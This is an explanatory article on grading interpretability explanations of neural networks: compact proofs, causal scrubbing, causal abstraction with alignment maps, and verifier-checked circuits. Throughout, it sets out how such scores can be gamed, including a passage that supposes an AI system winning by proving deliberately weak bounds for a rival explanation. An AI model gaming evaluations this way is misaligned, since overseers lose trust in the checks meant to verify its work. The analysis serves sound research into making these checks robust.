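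Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron has an angle φ in its input weights and almost exactly twice that angle in its output weights. The angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and k is the frequency. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in the usual approximation of the area under a curve.

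This gives an error bound that holds for every a, b and c at once and takes time proportional to the number of neurons to compute. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the error at any point under a rectangle is at most twice the distance to the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these maximum errors gives the bound. In the network the team studied most closely, the bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. A bound of 100% would be vacuous, because guessing zero every time would do as well. The actual error, found by brute force, was 3% to 5%.

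The guarantee is more than ten times too loose because the proof adds the rectangles' errors as if they all had the same sign. The errors partly cancel, since the network overestimates the area in one stretch and underestimates it in the next. Gross says on AXRP that the team knows which points the network uses but not why those points approximate the integral so well. He adds that whenever he got stuck trying to shorten a proof, he found something he hadn't understood.

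Here it is hard to separate missing understanding from weak technique. Yip and colleagues can describe the cancellation but don't know how to calculate it efficiently, and their attempts to account for it gave bounds that were too crude. The structureless noise in the networks that find the largest number posed a similar problem.

An ordinary regression revealed another gap that the bound did not show. According to the integral account, the scores should shrink when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. A formula with this shrinkage explained 86% of the variation in the scores, while one without it explained 98%. The team traced the difference to a weaker component in each neuron, at twice the main frequency, which boosts the right answer in exactly those cases. The proof covered only the main frequency, so leaving this component out of the explanation did not loosen the bound.

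For the shuffle networks, Wu and colleagues guessed how a neuron's output weights relate to its input weights by analogy with what Yip and colleagues had found for modular addition.

### How someone could game the comparison

Nobody in these studies was trying to get a bad explanation certified. The coset account was an honest attempt, made before anyone graded it, so its failure shows that grading by proof can reveal gaps that researchers overlooked. That is little evidence of how well the grading works on explanations that an optimiser has designed to score well.

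Wu and colleagues came closest to optimisation when they sorted neurons into groups automatically. The groupings varied between attempts, so they made several for each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound. This selection is harmless because the bounds are sound, and the same was true when Gross and colleagues tried many proof strategies.

The comparison between accounts has no such protection, because soundness limits how high a bound can go but not how low. Wu and colleagues wrote the programs for both their own account and the coset account, and a careless program for the rival would have been just as sound as a careful one. There is no sign that they were careless, and the fact that they trained extra networks without the bias term suggests they were careful. But an AI system rewarded for beating a rival explanation could win by proving the weakest bound it can for that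 rival. If each side wrote the program for its own account, neither would have a reason to do this.

The choice of what to bound also affects the grade. When Wu and colleagues adapted their method to bound loss instead of accuracy, they got no meaningful bounds, even from their own explanation. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into two halves, x/2 and |x|/2, and their figures of 48% to 70% cover only the second. This was reasonable because the first half contributes nothing to the integral and is easy to compress separately. When they bounded the whole function by the same method, the error bound was larger than the integral's average size at one of the four frequencies and only 5% to 19% smaller at the other three.

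## Causal scrubbing and the false hypotheses it accepts

Wu and colleagues had to write a separate program for each explanation they graded by proof, and a weak program could make a good explanation look worthless. Causal scrubbing doesn't require these programs. A researcher states a hypothesis precisely, and an algorithm works out which changes to the network should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, makes them and measures how much they damage the network's performance. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It wanted a check that could eventually run on explanations found by algorithms or AI systems as well as by people, so it matters whether a false explanation can pass.

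### How the test works

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that a person can follow, and a matching that pairs every node of the simpler graph with a node of the network. In the network's graph, each node is a step in the computation, and arrows connect each step to the steps it feeds. The researcher considers any unmatched network node unimportant.

In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers, and its nodes A, B and C feed into D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks the same for the second, and D checks whether at least one of them does. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter. If this is right, A's activation on one input whose first number exceeds 3 can replace its activation on any other such input.

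The algorithm makes all such replacements at once, working backwards from the output. Suppose it starts from the input (5, 6, 7).

1. D should be true for this input, so the algorithm randomly draws another input for which D should be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. In (8, 0, 4), only the first number exceeds 3. For A, the algorithm draws any input whose first number exceeds 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, it draws any input whose second number doesn't, such as (7, 2, 5).
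3. C takes its activation from a completely random input. So does anything that reaches A or B from a number that shouldn't matter to it.
4. The network computes its output from this patchwork, and the algorithm measures the loss against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

Repeating this many times gives an average loss for the "scrubbed" network. The score is the share of performance recovered,

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network),

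where L_network is the normal loss and L_shuffled is the loss when the right answers are in random order. A score of 100% means that the swaps cost nothing on average. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%.

Many earlier ablations used zeros or averages instead of activations from other inputs. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a longer account of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a network that has learned to use a backup component whenever its main one is inactive. Setting the main component to zero switches on the backup, so performance barely changes and the main component looks unimportant. An activation from a different input leaves the backup off and gives the network wrong information, so performance drops, as it should. Resampling is still much less severe than the pessimal ablation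 in the proofs by Gross and colleagues, because it uses a typical replacement.

### Matching brackets

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. They already had an explanation of the network, in which two attention heads compare the totals and a third checks the running count.

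| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare totals, a third checks the running count | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but the first two also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adding how the third head gets its information instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
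| Adding both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (right answers shuffled) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The full explanation recovered only 72%, and even that figure looks high mainly because the baseline, shuffled answers, is so weak. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed network. This comparison is a little unfair, since scrubbing leaves the network very confident, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. On accuracy, the scrubbed network does beat the 74% achieved by always answering "unbalanced".

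The first hypothesis in the table leaves out the check on the opening bracket, yet it recovered 88%. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody could have detected the omission from this score, because the feature they had named and the one the network uses nearly always agree. A first-layer head was supposed to supply the bracket count to the two heads. In another experiment, they replaced this input with the first-layer head's output on a random string, and the share recovered fell only from 88% to 84%.

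### Induction heads

The second test concerned the standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue repeated text. If the name "Dursley" has already appeared as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the next time the model reaches "urs" it should predict "ley". In this account, a first-layer head marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the token marked "urs", which is "ley", and copies it to the output.

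Chan and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer model, on tokens after which induction tends to be useful. Giving the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the account recovered 35% of that difference. When they tested its three parts separately, the part about what the induction heads copy recovered 90%, the part about how tokens get their marks recovered 79%, and the part about what the heads search for recovered only 51%.

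The team then refined the hypothesis. Including the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens raised the score to 62%, and letting the induction heads match on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving several first-layer heads untouched raised it to 91%, but the hypothesis then made no claim about how those heads worked. A more specific version scored 86%, and adding a rough rule for when the marking head attends to something other than the previous token brought this to 89%. Anyone choosing by score alone would have picked the 91% version, even though it explains less than the 89% version.

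### Unwelcome results

The method deserves some credit for producing results that researchers did not want. The 35% result was evidence against an explanation that many people in the field had accepted, and the 72% result was evidence against the team's own. In a later review posted under Redwood's article, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote that its core contribution was "to produce negative results about interpretability". The results led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later.

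However, the induction result was not a complete surprise, because some of the researchers behind the original account guessed roughly the right score when Chan and colleagues described the experiment to them. It is also unclear how bad the result was. In another comment under Redwood's article, one of the developers regretted having thought that the scores were easy to interpret. The developer found it plausible that explanations with such scores were good enough for safety work, but also that they were nearly useless.

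Like the coset account, these explanations were proposed in good faith, so their low scores are weak evidence of whether the test would reject a false explanation designed to pass it.

### Gains that cancel losses

Testing whether causal scrubbing accepts false explanations requires a system whose mechanism is already known. In 2023, researchers using Redwood's software built small programs and tested right and wrong hypotheses about them. One program added four digits from left to right. The correct hypothesis had a squared error of zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. When the researchers tested all 24 possible orders of addition, those further from the true order had larger errors, as they should.

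Causal scrubbing accepted a false hypothesis in a simpler case. A network receives two bits and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, but it just outputs the first bit. The hypothesis is that only the second bit matters, so the algorithm can swap any two inputs with the same second bit, which makes the first bit random.

| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Normal error | Average error after swaps |
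|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps worsen performance on two inputs and improve it by the same amount on the other two. The average therefore doesn't change, and the hypothesis passes even though it specifies the wrong bit.

This network is no better than chance, but cancellation also happens in better ones. Suppose a program adds three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, then adds 2 by mistake, so that its error is always 2. Under the false hypothesis that the final number is irrelevant, the error is 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time, and 2 the rest of the time. The average is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. Both examples depend on the network making mistakes that a swap can repair,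 so little of this cancellation can happen in a nearly perfect network.

Looking at each input separately would expose both cases, but it would not help when parts of the network cancel each other out on every input. Chan and colleagues imagine a network in which induction heads add 10 to the score of the right token, other heads subtract 3, and further components add 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the induction heads accounts for the whole total of 10 but misses the other two mechanisms. They think such an exact match would be rare in practice, although it could happen if someone kept adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the numbers agreed.

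A related problem appeared by accident in the bracket network. The hypothesis was that the third head receives the result of the running-count test at each position in the string. The algorithm therefore replaced the activation at each position with one from another string that gave the same result. This recovered 77%, because some replacements carried other signs of an unbalanced string, and a single one could flip the answer. Chan and colleagues then split each activation into two parts and drew them from different strings, which raised the score to 81%. Using four parts raised it to 84%. The finer hypotheses made more claims and should have been harder to satisfy, but they scored higher because mixing several strings diluted the other signs of imbalance. The researchers rejected the improvement as illegitimate, although an optimiser rewarded for the score would have kept it.

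### A hypothesis that contains the answers

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a more blatant way to cheat. A network is asked for the value of a bit that it cannot compute. It can guess, or it can answer "I don't know" and score 0. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The network's best strategy is to guess in easy mode and abstain in hard mode, which earns 0.25 points on average if the two modes are equally common.

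Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network outputs the right answer in hard mode. For a hard input whose right answer is 1, the algorithm swaps in other inputs on which the network should output 1 under this hypothesis. Half of them are hard inputs, on which the network really abstains, and half are easy inputs on which it happens to guess 1. The scrubbed network therefore answers half of the hard cases, and it is always correct because the swapped inputs were chosen using the right answers. It averages 5 points on the hard cases. It loses half of its points in easy mode, but its overall average is about 2.6, ten times what the real network earns.

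A score far above 100% would look suspicious, but someone cheating could use the surplus to hide a shortfall elsewhere and keep the total near 100%.

Unlike a sound proof, causal scrubbing does not limit how high an explanation can score, because ignoring a connection inside a network can improve or harm the network's performance. The method's developers write in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* that they might have hoped for something like a proof checker, "but this doesn't work". They suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

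Drawing more samples would not fix any of these failures, but it would help with rare inputs. Each bracket score came from 2,000 samples, so a swap that goes badly wrong once in 10,000 draws would probably not appear in those samples.

One of the developers proposed, in a comment under Redwood's article, that researchers search for explanations with high scrubbing scores but judge the project by whether those explanations help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. This would catch explanations that had merely exploited the score, as long as nobody optimised them for the second task too.

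### Hypotheses that allow no real swaps

A hypothesis that proposes the whole network as the explanation gets a perfect score. Under it, two activations are interchangeable only if they are identical, so the swaps change nothing and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The score is calculated only from losses, so it doesn't measure how much the hypothesis explains. Gross and colleagues rule out this empty explanation by counting the length of the proof. Chan and colleagues had no settled solution, though they suggest a limit on how far a hypothesis may restrict the random swaps.

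Another option is to test separately whether an explanation includes more than it needs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests, including one for minimality, to published circuits. One circuit passed the minimality test. In two others, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

A hypothesis can also pass because it is vague. Suppose a program checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. For whole numbers from 1 to 9, this is equivalent to checking whether x is greater than y, so a hypothesis with that check as its only node correctly describes the program's outputs and passes perfectly. But a reader could easily mistake it for a description of how the program works, and would then predict the wrong output for x = −1 and y = 2. A more detailed hypothesis, with a node for each step, would contain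 claims that the test could refute.

The test is also uninformative when no two inputs share the property in the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher thinks a head stores the average of a list of measurements, and every list in the data has a different average. The test can then replace each activation only with itself, so the network runs unchanged and the score is 100%, whatever the head stores.

A researcher who can write down a formula for the activation has a partial remedy. Chan and colleagues did this for the bracket network, where they thought one head encoded the proportion of opening brackets along a particular direction. They split the head's activation into the value predicted by the formula and an error, then resampled the error freely. The loss hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.53, which supports the formula. A reader of Redwood's article suggested a different remedy, making changes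 that ought to break the behaviour and checking that they do. The developers replied that such changes might put the network in states it never normally enters, where even a correct explanation could fail the test.

### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

The developers' main answer to cancellation is an adversary, an idea they credit largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another AI safety organisation. The adversary can add a second hypothesis to the first, and the algorithm then makes only the swaps that both allow. If the score changes a lot, the first hypothesis left out something important.

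In the two-bit example, the adversary can add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. This forbids the swaps between (0, 1) and (1, 1), which repaired mistakes, but still allows the harmful swaps between (0, 0) and (1, 0). The average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which exposes the false hypothesis. In the guessing game, the adversary can add that the mode matters. Hard inputs then no longer mix with easy ones, and the average falls from about 2.6 points to the network's real 0.25. In the bracket network, the adversary could require all the parts of an activation to come from the same string, which would bring the score back down to 77%.

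In a harsher version, proposed in later discussion of the method, the adversary picks the worst permitted replacement for each input. In the two-bit example, it would always swap (0, 0) with (1, 0) and leave the other two inputs alone. The network would then be wrong every time, with an average error of 1. A gain on one input can no longer offset a loss on another. However, the result is a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, because one bad swap on an unimportant detail can give a mostly correct explanation a terrible score.

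Neither version rejects hypotheses that allow no real swaps. The adversary can only choose among the permitted swaps or forbid more of them, and a hypothesis that names the whole network, or properties that no two inputs share, permits none that make a difference. Both versions also accept the vague hypothesis about 1/x, because every permitted swap is harmless on the numbers from 1 to 9.

The adversary also has to find the damaging swaps. A large network has too many possible swaps to try them all, so an explanation may pass only because the adversary was weaker than whoever wrote it. A verifier that bounds the effect of every permitted swap would not depend on anyone's skill at searching.

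Before testing a hypothesis, a researcher may redraw the network's graph in any form that gives the same outputs, for instance by splitting one component into a sum of two. Researchers need this freedom to express most realistic hypotheses. But the adversary has it too and may choose a graph with a different shape. In 2022, neither Chan and colleagues nor ARC knew how to combine two hypotheses whose graphs don't fit together.

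## Causal abstraction and the choice of alignment map

In causal scrubbing, the researcher decides which part of the network matches each step of the hypothesis. Causal abstraction is a related method in which an optimiser usually searches for the match. Under this method, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. The translation is called the alignment map, and the result of the test depends heavily on which maps the researcher allows.

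### Swapping one variable

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm has two intermediate variables, where B₁ represents whether the first pair matches and B₂ represents whether the second does. It outputs yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

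They also describe a small network that implements this algorithm. Suppose its four inputs, x₁ to x₄, are each 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal only if x₁ = x₂. Two more neurons do the same for x₃ and x₄, and later layers compare the results. The alignment map sets B₁ to true when the first two neurons are equal, and B₂ to true when the other two are.

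An interchange intervention tests the map by giving one variable the value it would have on a different input.

1. The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again no.
3. The algorithm runs on the base input, but with B₁ taken from the source. Now neither pair matches, so its answer changes to yes.
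4. The network runs on the base input, but with its first two neurons taken from the source, which changes them from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If the map is right, the network should also answer yes.

Both inputs give "no" on their own, so the network can't pass this test by repeating its answer to either one. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Each swap has its own right answer, so gains on some inputs can't cancel losses on others, although they can in causal scrubbing.

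### Training the map

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the pairs task, researchers couldn't match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of neurons until they rotated the activations. A rotation replaces the neurons' values with new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the old ones.

Distributed alignment search finds the rotation automatically. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the method matches each of the algorithm's variables to a few coordinates of the rotated activations. It rotates the activations for the base and source inputs, swaps those coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

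Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that researchers using this search mostly ignore how the map works and treat a low training error as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The optimiser is therefore lowering the same error that researchers use to judge the explanation. It can do this only to a limited extent when the map is a rotation, but some researchers use more flexible maps. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains non-linear maps in much the same way, by swapping activations between prompts that have a feature and prompts that lack it.

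### A map that supplies a missing variable

A second circuit for the pairs task, also from Geiger and colleagues, illustrates what a flexible map can do. It computes whether the first pair matches (D₁) and computes the final answer (D₂) directly from all four inputs. It then outputs D₂ without using D₁. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but anyone can deduce this from D₁ and D₂, because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal.

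Defining B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ agree" builds this deduction into the map. On the base input above, D₁ is true and D₂ is false, so B₂ is false. The swap makes B₁ false as well. The map translates these values back to D₁ = false and D₂ = true, the only circuit values that fit. The circuit then outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts.

Every other interchange intervention on this circuit succeeds too. The swap changes the output only because the map rewrites D₂, which is the answer itself.

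### Why almost any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for almost any network. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then for every algorithm that solves the network's task there is a map that passes every interchange intervention. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
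- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest. The team proves that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

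The proof builds a map that contains all the answers. Different inputs produce different activations, so a layer's activations identify the input, and the map can give each input a code number and write it into every coordinate. Suppose the base input has code 17, the source has code 42, and the layer has one coordinate for B₁ and one spare. The base becomes (17, 17) and the source (42, 42). To find B₁, the map looks up the input whose code is in B₁'s coordinate and runs the algorithm on it.

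Swapping B₁ produces (42, 17), which no input produces without a swap. The map has to turn this pair back into activations, but nothing so far determines which ones. By the third assumption, some activations would make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Tiny changes to those activations leave the answer the same, so uncountably many activations would work. There are only countably many inputs and swaps, so the map can always send (42, 17) to activations that nothing else uses.

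Such a map is an enormous lookup table. The theorem shows that it exists, but not that training would find it or that a map trained on some inputs would work on others.

### Untrained networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what training could find, using a reversible neural network as the non-linear map. They first trained a three-layer network on the pairs task until it was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fitted much worse in the third layer, which might suggest where the network stores those variables. With the non-linear map, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where they were. They then repeated the test on an untrained network with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

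The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models. A short text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to continue with the other name. The algorithm's only variable is whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest learned the task, but the non-linear map scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

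The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't do the task on their own. They name the right person only when the map is used to intervene on them. The map wasn't just memorising whole sentences, because the test sentences were new to it. More likely, random networks preserve enough information about the input for the map to do the task itself.

The team also trained networks to use a known algorithm. The task's input is three pairs, and the answer is yes if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair and each outer pair both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. A rival algorithm first checks whether either outer pair matches, then whether the middle pair does too.

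| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Score for that algorithm, with rotations | Score for the rival, with rotations | Gap with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joint checks | About 100% | About 75% | Almost none |
| Outer pairs first | About 100% | About 65% | None |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both cases, and the non-linear maps didn't.

Even with the non-linear map, one algorithm for the original pairs task scored only about 50%. Its variable stored the whole first object. The map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but its accuracy stayed below 55% with 1.28 million. The team concludes that the map was probably too small, since the network seemed to keep the necessary information. An algorithm can therefore fail the test when the non-linear map is limited, but the failure may reflect the map's size more than how the network works.

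### Goodharting through a free parameter

Let IIA(A, N, φ) be the interchange intervention accuracy for algorithm A, network N and map φ. After distributed alignment search, the researcher in effect reports

S(A, N) = the highest IIA(A, N, φ) over all φ in V,

where V is the set of allowed maps. If V contains every reversible map, S is 100% for every pair of algorithm and network that meets the theorem's assumptions. A score that is the same for all of them can't help anyone choose between algorithms. The explanation passes every intervention test, and the researcher learns nothing about how the network works.

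A sound proof can't give a bound better than the true value, but this score has no such limit. The map is a free parameter, and adjusting it can raise the score to 100% however poorly the algorithm describes the network. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the researcher sets the optimiser to find a map that raises the score.

More swaps of the same kind wouldn't help, since the theorem covers all of them. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes an error measure that can also include interventions on variables the explanation treats as irrelevant. These interventions would expose some incomplete explanations, but an unrestricted map could probably be fitted to these tests too.

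### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and using them made it possible to tell the rival algorithms apart in the experiment above. In the largest Pythia model, the score with linear maps also rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

Linear searches can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search inside two versions of a language model for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

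But such a failure could also mean that the model stores the carry non-linearly, where a rotation will miss it. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, though they know of no example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which led Sutter and colleagues to suspect that these maps, too, can partly learn the task. Restricting the map to linear ones thus removes much of the freedom to fit it, but assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, which the test can't establish.

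*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and fixes the map in advance. It builds a smaller model whose variables are activations retained from the original network, so there is no alignment to train. However, these activations may not correspond to anything as readable as "the first pair matches".

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Another reply is that a real explanation should hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on different names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained version of the largest Pythia model. It still scored 100% on the trained version, where a linear map also did fairly well.

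This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one task, and distinguishing a trained network from an untrained one is easier than distinguishing two plausible algorithms in the same network. The result also depended on the choice of test, since new names exposed the problem but new sentences with familiar names didn't. Someone has to decide which differences between training and test inputs matter, so there is still freedom in choosing the test set, if not the map. An author who knew the test names in advance could train on them.

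The map in the proof sends swapped states to activations that no input would produce, so such activations may be another warning sign. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how far interventions push activations from their natural range and examines how this distance relates to accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Charging for complexity

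A researcher could also penalise complicated maps. Maps with one or two layers fitted the largest Pythia model perfectly after enough training, while the untrained model needed a more complex map. The complexity needed for a good fit is therefore informative about the network even when the best score isn't.

It is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may memorise the answers. Researchers proposed controlling for a probe's capacity to memorise, measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, or preferring probes with short descriptions, but they never resolved the debate.

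One option, borrowed from compact proofs, is to count the map's operations towards the explanation's length, so that hiding the algorithm inside the map would lengthen the explanation and count against it. But someone would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and that choice can affect which explanation scores best.

### Tying the map to what the network represents

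The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem about physical objects. They argued that claims about what an object computes become trivial if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relationships. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it holds even when the causal relationships match.

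They accept its conclusion. Even a contrived map would, in principle, let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables, so they are inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm. But they deny that this always explains much. They argue that a good explanation should also predict how the network will behave on new inputs or after further training, and that this requires variables "native to how the system works".

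Their account of representation partly explains this phrase. Part of a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The third requirement conflicts with the search for a perfect fit. If a network sometimes treats two different objects as the same, we can describe it as comparing objects and making mistakes, or as perfectly following an odder rule that includes the mistakes. Calling them mistakes means preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

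This explains what is wrong with the contrived maps, but it doesn't give a procedure for excluding them. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task. Choosing a map then means deciding what counts as native to a particular network, and a person has to defend that decision by argument.

### Finding the variables without fitting an algorithm

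Two results from 2026 approach the problem by separating the search for structure from the search for a particular algorithm. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with activations already divided into blocks, each matched to one concept. They find that one can reversibly rewrite the values within each block and reorder the coordinates without breaking any explanation built on those blocks, as long as one also updates the match between blocks and concepts. Any other reversible change breaks at least one explanation.

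The map that rescued the second pairs circuit is of the harmful kind if D₁ and D₂ are separate blocks, because it mixes them to create B₂. Some learning methods can recover blocks, leaving only the harmless ambiguity, if their assumptions about the data hold. Fixing the blocks this way before anyone proposes an algorithm would remove the freedom to mix them for a better score. It would not show that the blocks are right for the network or which concept belongs to each, so part of that freedom would move to the earlier choices of blocks and concepts.

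*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) instead tests whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. Sun and Toneva create variants of each network by changing components that shouldn't affect the algorithm. If both networks use the same algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other network as to its own original. The score runs from 0, when the networks are easy to tell apart, to 1, when they are indistinguishable.

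They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task with Juana and Kristi, scores averaged 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

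The method doesn't use a proposed algorithm, so there is no map to fit to one. But it still makes a linear assumption, because it measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's. In the language models, it also relies on earlier circuit research to identify which components are safe to change. A high score shows only that two networks probably work alike, so someone still has to explain one of them by other means.

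## Circuits certified by neural network verifiers

A circuit is a weaker explanation than an algorithm fitted with an alignment map because it doesn't specify what its components compute. There is no map to adjust, but the choice of components can still be adjusted. Automated searches make that choice by testing one candidate circuit after another. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan ran such a search with a verifier instead of the usual test on sampled inputs.

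### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of allowed inputs and a description of a forbidden output. It proves that no allowed input leads to the forbidden output, finds one that does, or runs out of time. For example, a verifier can check whether tiny changes to the pixels of a handwritten 7 could make a network classify it as a 1.

Modern verifiers bound each neuron with linear functions of the input, which usually give tighter results than plain intervals. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. For ReLU networks, enough splitting determines whether any property defined by linear constraints on inputs and outputs holds, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

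Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading entrant in the field's annual competition. Eight teams took part in the 2025 round (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). They had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test problems, which made it harder to tune a tool to those problems.

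Verifiers are sound in theory, but their guarantees can fail in practice for two reasons. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that these guarantees, like those of the compact proofs, ignore rounding errors, which depend on the order in which a deployed network does its additions. The software may also contain bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for them with false claims that no verifier should certify, and it exposed bugs deliberately planted in α,β-CROWN once they were large enough. Small errors matter more when a search runs thousands of verifier queries and keeps whatever passes, because it then favours circuits that benefit from the errors.

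### Comparing a circuit with its network

To test a circuit C, Hadad and colleagues run the network with every component outside C fixed at some value, usually zero. The circuit is input-robust around an image x if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within ε of x,

where f_G(z) is the full network's score for the correct answer, f_C(z) is the circuit's score, and δ is the tolerance. "Within ε" means that no pixel differs by more than ε. The region contains infinitely many images, so no sample can cover it.

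A verifier normally checks one network, but this condition involves two, so the team joins two copies of the network into one and feeds both the same image. One copy is intact, and the other has everything outside the circuit held fixed. The verifier then checks whether any image in the region could make the two copies' scores differ by more than δ.

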